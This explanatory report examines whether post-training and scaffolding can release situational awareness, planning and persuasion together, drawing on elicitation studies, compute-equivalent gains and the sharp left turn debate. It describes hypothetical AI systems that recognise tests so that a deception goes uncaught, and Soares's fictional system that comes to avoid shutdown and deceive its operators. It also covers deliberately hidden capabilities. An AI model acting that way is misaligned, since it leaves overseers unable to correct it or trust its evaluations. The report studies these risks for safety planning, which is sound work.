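# Whether post-training and scaffolding release several latent AI capabilities at once

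## What pretraining leaves in a model and how it is brought out

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next fragment of text, or token, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The longest stage of training, pretraining, produces a base model, and all later training is called post-training. Developers then write software, called a scaffold, that lets the finished model use tools and work through long tasks. A base model often has abilities that do not show in ordinary use, and post-training and scaffolding bring some of them out. AI safety researchers disagree about whether one such step can bring out several dangerous abilities at once, particularly understanding of its own situation, planning and persuasion.

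### The stages of training

Pretraining has a single objective, which is to predict the next token. At each position *t* in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) over trillions of tokens. Nothing in this objective refers to questions, answers or users. Whatever improves prediction tends to stay in the weights. This includes grammar and facts, and also proofs, plans and sales pitches, because people write those down too.

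Most developers keep their training recipes private, but the Allen Institute for AI published everything for its Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives an unusually full view of how training is divided between stages. The larger model, with 32 billion weights, was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text. Base training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Near the end of base training, the team added a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens heavy in mathematics and code, in which they deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. This short stage raised the base model's composite mathematics score from 48 to about 70. A comparison of a recent base model with its post-trained version therefore starts from a base already trained on some of what post-training teaches.

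Supervised fine-tuning comes next. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the usual sequence, this stage keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, so the model learns to answer a prompt instead of continuing it. Preference training then uses comparisons between a better and a worse answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

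Reasoning training, which the literature also calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards or RLVR, swaps the reward model for a fixed rule that checks whether the final answer is right. One common algorithm, GRPO, runs as follows. The model writes a group of *G* answers to one problem, the checker gives each a reward *R*ᵢ, and the tokens of answer *i* get the weight

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*).

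Training makes answers with a positive weight more likely and the others less likely. If all *G* answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the problem provides no signal. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that reinforcement learning cannot improve a model that never produces a correct answer. They gave six base models 500 competition problems, with eight attempts at each, and found that all six produced enough correct answers for training to start.

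All these steps change the weights but not the network's architecture, so processing a single token takes the same computation as before. They affect some skills much more than others. Ettinger and colleagues scored Olmo 3 after each stage. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, it got 66% after supervised fine-tuning, 71% after preference training and 73% after reasoning training. Another 21 days of reasoning training raised this to 78%. Across the same stages, its score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 37 to 68, while its score for recalling obscure facts fell from 33 to 31.

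### Longer thinking and better software

Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, with its weights fixed. Each token the model writes takes one pass through the network and then becomes input to the next pass, so a model that writes out two thousand tokens of working applies far more computation to a question than one that answers in a word, and it can use its intermediate results. Developers can also use the computation to make many separate attempts and pick one. Reasoning training and inference-time compute go together in practice, because the training produces models that write long working, and the gain appears only when the models generate those extra tokens.

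A scaffold also leaves the model's weights unchanged, and instead changes the software around the model. In a typical loop, the model proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model proposes the next action. The scaffold may also store notes that would otherwise be lost from the model's input. How much a scaffold improves performance depends heavily on what it is compared with. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solves 33.6% of a set of coding tasks under one scaffold and 53.6% under another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 68% with a scaffold made for programming and 34% with a general-purpose one.

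Newer results show much smaller differences between scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026), a coding benchmark, tested three models under three scaffolds each. Accuracy hardly changed for two of the models, and for the third, Inkling, one scaffold trailed the others by 6 to 8 points. The scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, though one model used twice as many tokens per solved task under one scaffold as under another. The large gaps in earlier results probably mostly reflect how much of a model's ability a badly matched scaffold can hide. At least in programming, the choice of scaffold matters little once several decent ones exist for a kind of task. The first decent scaffold for a new kind of task could still make a large difference.

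### Latent capability and elicitation

A latent capability is an ability that a model's weights already support but that ordinary use does not show. Elicitation means bringing it out by prompting, training or scaffolding.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) reports a test in which PaLM-2 Large, a Google model that had been through pretraining only, was asked whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. The question had to be set out with "Q:" and "A:", because without that cue a base model continues the question instead of answering it. With default decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, the model answered that Cage was born in an odd year. Wang and Zhou then made the model start with less probable first tokens and continue as usual, and one of these attempts gave "1964, an even year", which is correct. The birth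 year was therefore already in the weights, but the default answer gave "odd" before the year was in the text for later tokens to draw on.

The same thing happened across a list of 100 celebrities, where the model's default answers were right 57% of the time, little better than chance. When Wang and Zhou generated ten answers from ten different first tokens and kept the one with the largest probability margin between its answer and the runner-up, accuracy rose to 95%. On school arithmetic, the method raised accuracy from 35% to 63%, close to the 68% of an instruction-tuned version. It helped less on complex artificial tasks, where the model rarely produced useful reasoning steps unless the prompt contained examples of them. Two years earlier, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) had reported large gains from adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer.

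Prompt format alone can hide a model's ability. Liu and colleagues tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 mathematics problems. It solved 69% when given only the question, 51% with Qwen's own template and 0% with the template from DeepSeek's reasoning work. Reinforcement learning that started from the 0% baseline would show a large gain, but much of it would come from correcting the formatting problem.

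*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter vocabulary. In its terms, a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good responses across representative inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself, so it can tell a model to act as a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from a developer who does not know the prompt that works. "Hidden" is narrower than "latent", which also includes abilities that a little fine-tuning would bring out.

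Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid abilities in models by training them to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it, while a multiple-choice test needed a few hundred demonstrations. Recovering one ability could also recover others, even ones hidden behind a different password. This shows that one small intervention can release several abilities at once, but in an artificial setting. The experimenters had hidden the abilities through similar training, so the same mechanism may have suppressed all of them, and one round of fine-tuning may have removed it. Nobody has shown that a shared mechanism like this holds back the abilities a base model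 fails to display.

Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* extends the idea to post-training as a whole. It compares post-training to Formula 1, where teams start the season with a new chassis and engine and then find most of their speed in adjustments. Its example is a small open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 through better post-training on mostly the same pretraining. Researchers dispute whether such training only releases abilities or also creates them, and the answer may depend on the method. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used mechanisms in the base model to reconstruct most of the gain from reinforcement learning, but little of the gain from imitating a stronger model's reasoning. Either way, a new method can produce an elicitation jump, a rise in what models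 can do without a larger pretraining run. Researchers sometimes express its size as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have had to grow to match it.

### Situational awareness, planning and persuasion

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, how developers train and test it, and what situation it is in, along with its use of that knowledge. The LessWrong glossary entry *Situational Awareness* quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who describes a cluster of skills that includes telling oneself apart from the rest of the world and understanding which outside forces have shaped oneself and still do. The most direct way to measure situational awareness is to quiz the model. The 2024 Situational Awareness Dataset, for instance, includes tasks in which a model must pick out text it wrote or judge whether a prompt comes from a test or a real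 user. Researchers also study that second skill, called evaluation awareness, separately. Some mix transcripts of tests with transcripts of real use and count how often a model sorts them correctly, while others check a model's reasoning for remarks that the task looks like a test.

Planning means choosing and ordering steps towards a goal, and revising them when a step fails. Puzzles with checkable solutions isolate it fairly well. Tests of agents measure planning together with many other things, usually by how long a task an agent can finish, counted in the time a human would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which draws on evidence from before December 2025, gives a doubling time of about seven months for the length of software tasks that agents can finish. An agent that completes longer tasks may plan better, but it may also just make fewer coding errors or have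 a better scaffold.

Persuasion means changing people's beliefs or actions through communication. To measure it, experimenters ask participants how much they agree with a claim, have them read a model's argument or talk with the model, and then ask again. The score is the change in agreement compared with the change in a control group or the change that human persuaders achieve. Some studies save money by using a second model in place of human participants, which leaves open whether people would have changed their views as much.

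### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Several of these measures record a propensity, meaning how often a model does something unasked. Having a model sort tests from real use shows whether it can tell them apart. Counting the remarks in its reasoning about being tested shows how often it brings this up, and that count can rise after training that taught it nothing about tests.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws the same distinction in its philosophical definition of a capability, under which a system can do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models capability and propensity mathematically. For a capability of level *θ* and a task of difficulty *b*, the chance of success is σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function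 and *a* sets its steepness, so more capability never lowers the chance of success. For a propensity, the paper multiplies two such curves, one rising and one falling, so success requires a *θ* between a lower and an upper limit. It gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15, and a model can miss it by being too reckless or too timid. In the paper's experiments, propensities and capabilities together predicted performance better than either did alone.

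Capability and propensity are easily confused in persuasion tests. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. A low score could thus mean weak ability or little tendency to manipulate, and post-training can change that tendency in days. Methods for measuring propensities are still new. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Code of Practice suggests taking propensities into account, and it was still assembling basic test material in October 2026.

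### Why the interval matters

The capability gap between two abilities is the distance, in pretraining compute or in time, between the points at which each crosses a threshold of concern. Much safety planning relies on this gap without naming it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort, which lets developers test their methods on each generation of models and correct those methods before the next. The plan can tolerate surprises as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. This report concerns the last condition. If a single ability leaps ahead, the others still limit what the model can do in real tasks, and developers have time to respond.

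If models become good at recognising tests well before they can plan far ahead, developers will find remarks about testing in the transcripts, realise that their scores may be misleading, and build more realistic tests while the models' longer schemes still fail. If both abilities arrive in one update, the first model able to carry out a long deception will also be the first able to recognise the tests meant to catch it, and developers will have no earlier model to learn from that recognises tests but plans badly.

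DeepMind's plan says that some level of coherence in reasoning might unlock different capabilities "all at once", but treats this as unlikely and expects the effect to be small because abrupt jumps have been rare in other technologies. It also acknowledges that many studies of smooth progress hold the scaffold fixed and vary only scale, so improvements in scaffolding or post-training might reveal larger jumps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use. A laboratory can choose when to deploy a new method of its own, but if outsiders discover one that works through the public interface of a model already in service, users would have the new abilities before the developer had tested for any of them.

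## Three views: released together, released unevenly, or released in a fixed order

Researchers hold three views of how abilities relate to one another inside a model, and each implies a different answer to whether one new method could bring out situational awareness, planning and persuasion together. In the first, many abilities depend on a single faculty, so a method that releases it would bring out all of them. In the second, an ability improves roughly to the extent that developers supply data and rewards for it. In the third, pretraining determines both what post-training can bring out and in what order. Almost all the people who argue for these views were writing about alignment, forecasting, benchmark statistics or the cost of making a chatbot, rather than the interval between dangerous capabilities. Applying their arguments to that interval therefore takes a step or two that they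 did not supply.

### Released together

This case rests on three premises. The first is that understanding one's own situation, planning far ahead and changing people's minds mostly use one skill, sustained reasoning toward a goal. The second is that a pretrained model has most of the knowledge this skill requires but little of the skill itself. The third is that a single change to training or software can supply the missing skill. If all three are true, that change improves the three abilities at about the same time, however far apart they would have appeared under pretraining alone.

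The best-known defence of the idea that abilities share a core is Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, guesses that some team will eventually train a system that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He points out that humans reached the Moon without many generations of selection among rocket engineers. He argues that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well" because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. These lessons have a simple logical structure, just as a few laws of arithmetic explain countless facts about adding up bags of apples. On this view, enough training on enough different tasks pushes a system toward the same capabilities,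 regardless of which tasks the developer chose.

Soares adds that nothing comparable pulls a system's goals toward the ones its developers want, so he expects alignment to fail just as capabilities leap. The Alignment Forum's entry *Sharp Left Turn* uses that name for the combination. He illustrates it with a fictional developer, OpenMind, whose systems learn to accept shutdown in games and to answer moral questions correctly. After the turn, the training that stopped the system from fooling itself still works, but the training that made it accept shutdown fails, and the system acquires the goals of avoiding shutdown and deceiving its operators where that helps. Such a system has to know that operators can shut it down, plan around them and mislead them, which requires situational awareness, planning and something close to persuasion in the same model. The claim about capabilities can be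 true without the claim about goals, since a model could gain all three abilities in one step and remain well behaved.

Soares writes about training in general, while Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, discusses post-training and scaffolding in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024). He uses "unhobbling" to mean fixing the obvious ways in which models are handicapped by default. His list includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, scaffolds, tools and longer inputs. He notes that GPT-4's base model solved 5% of a set of agent tasks from the evaluation group METR, and the version OpenAI released solved 20%. Better post-training, tools and scaffolding raised the figure to nearly 40%. All three results came from the same pretraining.

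When Aschenbrenner wrote, models still could not think for long, which was a large handicap. He estimated that GPT-4 could coherently use a few hundred tokens of reasoning, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would correspond to months. He thought a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to correct errors, make plans and search for solutions. The model already had most of the raw abilities, he thought, and needed "a few extra skills on top to put it all together". He guessed that if a trade-off researchers had measured in the board game Hex carried over to language models, 10,000 times more thinking might help as much as about 1,000 times more pretraining compute, very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A jump of that size would carry a model past any two thresholds closer together than the jump, provided it helped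 both abilities equally. Aschenbrenner says his error bars are large and acknowledges that unhobbling might stop at expert chatbots.

His essay only partly fits the one-faculty view. Besides longer thinking, he wanted models to absorb the background of a job as a new employee does, and to operate a computer. These improvements could arrive in different years and help with different tasks. They amount to a common release only if longer thinking produces most of the gains.

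Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI gives the clearest statement of the view that capabilities are released together, though he leans against it. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, he describes a "deep" world in which one underlying ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers in that world can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. The early years of large language models looked like this, when next-token prediction on web text overtook specialized systems at one language task after another. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) offers a looser version, hypothesizing that three shared skills (persistence, dexterity and adaptability) underlie long autonomous work. It reports that a simple adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with a benchmark of real programming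 tasks. That correlation is striking, but it would also appear if developers had simply been improving both over the same period.

Soares supports his expectation with human evolution, in which one species came to outdo all others at, for example, flying fast and carrying cargo. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that this jump happened but explains it differently. In most animals, whatever an individual learns dies with it, and only genes pass to the next generation. Humans also pass on learning through culture. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Even if culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of that learning, it advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. On this account, the jump came from culture, while individual brains went on improving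 smoothly. AI developers don't delete billions of steps of learning after every adjustment, so they have no comparable gain to release. Pope also argues that human abilities broadened because people gradually widened their "training data", largely through science, and he sees no reason to expect sudden generality in AI without wider data.

This seriously weakens the evolutionary analogy but does much less to weaken the idea of an elicitation jump. A language model's pretraining data already covers a large part of written culture, and a latent capability is something the model has learned but can use only in a limited way. A method that let the model use more of what it had learned would not need broader data. Pope still thinks progress could be fast if AI systems do AI research or collect their own training data, but he expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human case and to allow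 experiments along the way.

Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that Pope explains only part of what made humans different. In his view, open-ended progress requires people to generate and pass on ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. He judged that the public models of the time did not do all of this to any significant degree, because what a model worked out in one conversation did not change its permanent knowledge. If these ingredients achieve little separately but a great deal together, adding the last one could release many abilities at once. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects instead to Pope's standard of evidence. Pope would disregard evolution entirely once its mechanism is understood and found not to apply to AI, and Mowshowitz replies that this rule would exclude most arguments from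 historical comparison. His objection to the rule is reasonable, but Soares still has only one historical example.

Soares's view is also far harder to test than Aschenbrenner's claim about longer thinking. Soares says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could models passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he can only hope to recognize those thresholds when he sees them.

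### Released unevenly

Burnham's alternative is a "contingent" world, in which models can have many separate abilities and developers must do unrelated work to improve each one. Customers want all of these abilities, so developers work on all of them and the scores rise together. Benchmark results look roughly the same in both worlds, so the joint rise of many scores from one model generation to the next does not prove that they reflect a shared faculty.

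Burnham leans slightly toward thinking that AI progress is contingent now, as it seemed to be when AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players but could do nothing else. One reason is a small second pattern in the benchmark data, in which Anthropic's models stand out at agentic tasks without being exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers developers' spending stronger evidence. Developers invest heavily in specialized data, including reinforcement-learning environments built for particular industries, and they would have less need to if training in one field improved all the others. In a contingent world, he writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for."

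Some abilities take far fewer resources to develop than others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They are discussing whether AI can automate AI research. Most evaluations of this use tasks where success is easy to check, and AI has progressed rapidly on those tasks. But when frontier agents wrote papers from open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected them. Kapoor and colleagues still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

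Under this argument, how much one round of reasoning training improves an ability depends on whether a fixed rule can check that ability. Such rules exist for proofs, programs and puzzle solutions, but not for persuasion, where somebody has to find out whether a person's mind changed. Few developers have a reason to train situational awareness at all. Planning should therefore improve sharply, at least the kind that puzzles and code require, while persuasion lags behind. The prediction for situational awareness is less clear, because some researchers argue that reasoning about how a task is graded helps on nearly any trained task. If so, developers are training this part of situational awareness unintentionally.

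The standard reply is that developers who pay to train different skills are partly paying for the same thing. Byrnes quotes a 2022 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that questions about what the world is like and how to find out have something like a single set of answers. Wrong beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which training penalizes, so very different training tasks all push a system toward those answers. Burnham himself allows that developers may be buying specialized environments and also getting excellent generalization from them. The early evidence Byrnes passes on is mixed. Rewarding correct answers to known problems also improved performance on new science and mathematics problems, but he had heard that the models got slightly worse at poetry, and he does not claim to know why.

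The rejected papers are weaker evidence than the phrase "growing chasm" suggests. One round of reviews measures how good agents are at a single date, and it takes at least two measurements to show that a gap is widening. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the reviews with newer models and scaffolds. Even if the gap is wide, both kinds of ability could have risen in the same update from very different starting points.

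### Released in a fixed order

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, using "alignment" to mean roughly what other researchers call post-training. The hypothesis holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. The team fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, using no reinforcement learning. Human raters compared its responses to 300 test prompts with those of other systems, and judged them at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

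This hypothesis implies a fixed order only with two further assumptions, neither of which Zhou and colleagues make. The first is that post-training, if it adds so little, can release only abilities the model gained in pretraining. The second is that post-training lowers the barrier to every ability by about the same amount, so the abilities that pretraining supports best appear first under any method. The second assumption is more doubtful, because the hypothesis does not require a method to help all abilities equally.

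A fixed order also doesn't determine how much time passes between the release of one capability and the next, so someone who accepts this view can still worry that there will be little or none. If a base model already supports situational awareness, planning and persuasion, one update could release all three on the same day. Researchers would see the order only if they applied the same update to a series of base models, each pretrained with more compute than the last.

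Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) challenged the hypothesis in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. Formatting mistakes mostly levelled off after 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling, and accuracy grew as a power of the number of examples. They also showed that preference ratings can mislead. A model trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples solved 14.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, while one trained on 1,000 mathematics examples solved 46.5%, yet GPT-4o preferred the less accurate model's answers 84% of the time. Since the LIMA result rests on preferences, it may reflect style more than ability. One finding does support the importance of pretraining, because the models' improvement curves did not cross, so a better base model stayed better after fine-tuning. However, this finding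 concerns how models rank on one task, so it doesn't show whether abilities within one model are released in a fixed order.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) made a second criticism in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a base model gains from changes to its final output layer alone. Such changes were enough to make answers safe and non-toxic, but left a gap in mathematics and in a test of truthfulness.

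Much of this dispute turned on the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "superficial". To remove it, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure a task by the length of the shortest program that performs it well enough. For a task *T*, a target score *δ* and a model with weights *θ*,

*C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*) is the length of the shortest program *P* that, with access to *θ*, scores at least *δ* on *T*.

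The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or weight changes. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need only a short program with a pretrained model but would need a very long one without a model. On the same kind of school mathematics problems, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%.

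Comparing versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 shows that pretraining made good performance possible and post-training shortened the program needed to reach it. With random weights, no program the team tried scored above 1.1%. With pretrained weights, the best score was 67.6%, but reaching it took a program of about five million bits. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score.

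Vergara-Browne and colleagues can answer both critics with this measure. Whether a task looks superficial depends on the target score, because a short program can achieve most of the score while the last few points may need far more information. Changing only the output layer was a poor way to adapt a model, producing programs that were neither short nor accurate. Their evidence also has limits. They can find short programs but cannot prove that no shorter ones exist, and the post-training data of these models included training material for the mathematics test. Post-training also raised the best mathematics score of another model, SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it may have done more than make existing performance reachable with a shorter program.

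None of the tasks tested planning, persuasion or situational awareness. Still, the measure provides a scale for how latent an ability is. A model is much closer to having an ability that a few hundred bytes can bring out than one that needs gigabytes. Measuring several dangerous abilities this way in one base model would show which of them a small update is likely to release first. The team similarly suggests using the measure to estimate how much releasing a model's weights would help people who want an unsafe capability.

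### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions.

1. Do the abilities share a faculty, or only a developer's budget? Joint progress in commercial models fits either answer. Separating them takes an experiment that trains one ability and leaves the others alone.
2. Does training on tasks with a checker carry over to tasks without one? Soares's attractor well requires that it does, and the expectation of an uneven jump requires that it mostly does not.
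3. Does post-training create abilities or only release them? If it creates them, pretraining cannot settle what comes out. The usual test compares the trained model with many attempts by its base model.
4. Does a new method help all abilities about equally? If it helps one much more than another, the order in which pretraining would have brought them can reverse.

Suppose researchers give one base model one round of reasoning training on mathematics and code, and measure its planning, persuasion and situational awareness before and after. None of the authors above made predictions in this form, but their premises imply the following.

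| Observation | Released together | Released unevenly | Released in a fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities the training did not reward | Rise along with the rewarded ones | Stay about level, or fall | Rise if the base model already supported them |
| Same method, different subject rewarded | Much the same abilities rise | Gains move to the new subject | Much the same abilities rise |
| Same update, weaker base model | Smaller rise across the board | Same uneven pattern, lower scores | Abilities that pretraining brings latest are missing |
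| A different method applied afterwards | Further rise across the board if it strengthens the faculty | Gains wherever developers aim it | Little left to release |

If all three abilities jumped after the update, that would be evidence against uneven release, but it would not show that they share a faculty, because pretraining might have produced each one separately. Repeating the update on weaker base models would help distinguish these explanations. If the abilities share a faculty, all three should weaken together, but if they developed separately, they should disappear one at a time.

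Commercial releases are poor evidence for choosing among the three views. Developers usually train a model on mathematics, code, agent tasks and conversation before releasing it, so its scores would rise together whichever view is correct. The most useful experiments start from an open base model and change one thing. They also need to use a prompt format that suits the base model and measure ability and propensity separately.

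## How unequal gains close or widen the gap between two capabilities

When a new method improves one ability more than another, the gap between them changes. Measuring that change requires a common unit, because ten points on a mathematics test can represent much more or less progress than ten points on a translation test. Researchers mostly use pretraining compute.

### Pricing a technique in pretraining compute

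*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines a technique's compute-equivalent gain as *C*′/*C*. Here *C* is the compute used to train a model as efficiently as possible, and *C*′ is the estimated compute that a model without the technique would need to match the first model's score with the technique. A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much as using five times the pretraining compute.

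Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a small model using a technique beat a larger model without it. Such a case gives a lower bound on the gain from the technique. For example, Toolformer has about six billion weights, and its developers fine-tuned it to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, compared with 1.5 × 10²² for Toolformer, so on those tests the tools helped as much as increasing pretraining compute at least 20-fold. The tools did not significantly improve translation, even though one of them was a translation system.

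The paper sorts techniques into five types. The table gives one example of each, with its fine-tuning compute as a share of pretraining compute and its inference compute as a multiple of ordinary use.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | 1× |
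| Prompting | Worked reasoning in the prompt | About 9 on two mathematics tests; less on others | None | Up to 10× |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80× |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | About 200× |
| Better data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical text | Over 67 on mathematics; about 5 on broader technical tests | 10% | 1× |

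Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many had one above 20, but the same technique could have a large gain on one task and none on another. Letting a model look up similar passages while it predicts text had a gain of 43 on one dataset and almost none on two others. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many standard language tests. More pretraining, by contrast, usually helps on all kinds of tasks, so a model with a gain of 20 on some test matches a model with 20 times the pretraining only on tasks like that one.

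These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, before reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, fits an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. It then uses the curve to estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times more compute to match o1, its reasoning counterpart, on a set of hard science questions. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100, while reasoning training probably increased training compute by less than 20%. A comparison of two versions of Claude suggested that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain, if the newer version was the older one with reasoning training added.

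Reasoning models improved on most benchmarks, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on competition mathematics as on the science questions. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and scores for writing fiction and for guessing where a photograph was taken hardly rose. Epoch AI suspects that tasks with easily checked answers benefit most, but notes exceptions. For example, several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on a test of creative, open-ended answers.

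The estimates for scaffolds are weaker. GPT-3.5 in the LATS scaffold beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt on a programming test, and the gain is put at more than 10 because GPT-4 had taken about ten times the training compute. For a question-answering test, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain near 400 by drawing a line through two models' scores, but they call this estimate very uncertain. Later comparisons rarely use these units, but the similar results of competent scaffolds on *SWE-Bench Pro V2* suggest that switching between them now gives a gain close to 1 in programming. Those results reveal little about how much a scaffold helps compared with no scaffold.

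### How two thresholds move

Let L_A and L_B be the base-10 logarithms of the compute at which pretraining alone brings a model to the thresholds for capabilities A and B, with A coming first. A technique with a compute-equivalent gain of *G* is worth *g* = log₁₀ *G* orders of magnitude, so a tenfold gain is worth 1. If the technique is worth g_A for one capability and g_B for the other, models that use it cross the thresholds at L_A − g_A and L_B − g_B. The new gap is

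|(L_B − L_A) − (g_B − g_A)|.

Only the difference between the two gains affects the gap. If it is larger than the original gap, B comes first.

Suppose, for illustration, that capability A has a threshold of 25 and capability B has a threshold of 26.5. (A common estimate for GPT-4 is about 25.3.) Equal gains of 2 lower the thresholds to 23 and 24.5 and keep the gap at 1.5. A model already trained at 24.8, which had neither capability, now has both. Gains of 0.5 for A and 1.8 for B lower the thresholds to 24.5 and 24.7, which shrinks the gap to 0.2, and the same model also gets both. Gains of 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B lower the thresholds to 23.2 and 26.3, which widens the gap to 3.1, and the model gets A but is still 1.5 short of B.

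Two capabilities can therefore arrive together because a technique improves both by a large amount, or because it improves the later one more. Developers would see the same result in an existing model either way, but their options afterwards differ. If both capabilities made the same large gain, developers can apply the technique to smaller models, between 23 and 24.5, and study A without B. This gives them much of the experience with A alone that they missed, though the newest model did not provide the warning they expected. If B gained more, only models between 24.5 and 24.7 have A alone, and a developer may not have a model in that range.

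An equal gain can release two capabilities at once only if it is larger than the original gap between them. Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain from reasoning training is one order of magnitude, so two capabilities more than a factor of ten apart would still arrive separately if both gained that much. Differences between gains could easily matter more. The fourfold difference in gains between competition mathematics and science questions is 0.6 orders of magnitude, and two capabilities at opposite ends of Epoch AI's range would move two orders of magnitude relative to each other.

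The formula simplifies by treating each gain as a constant. Worked reasoning in the prompt usually helps larger models more. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a scaling law for how pretraining compute changes the learning curve of later reinforcement learning, so there too the gain depends on the base model. A technique that helps larger models more can narrow the gap between two capabilities even if it helps both equally at any given scale. Suppose its gain grows by half an order of magnitude for each additional order of magnitude of pretraining compute. Each additional order then counts as 1.5 orders, and thresholds that were 1.5 orders apart end up 1.0 apart.

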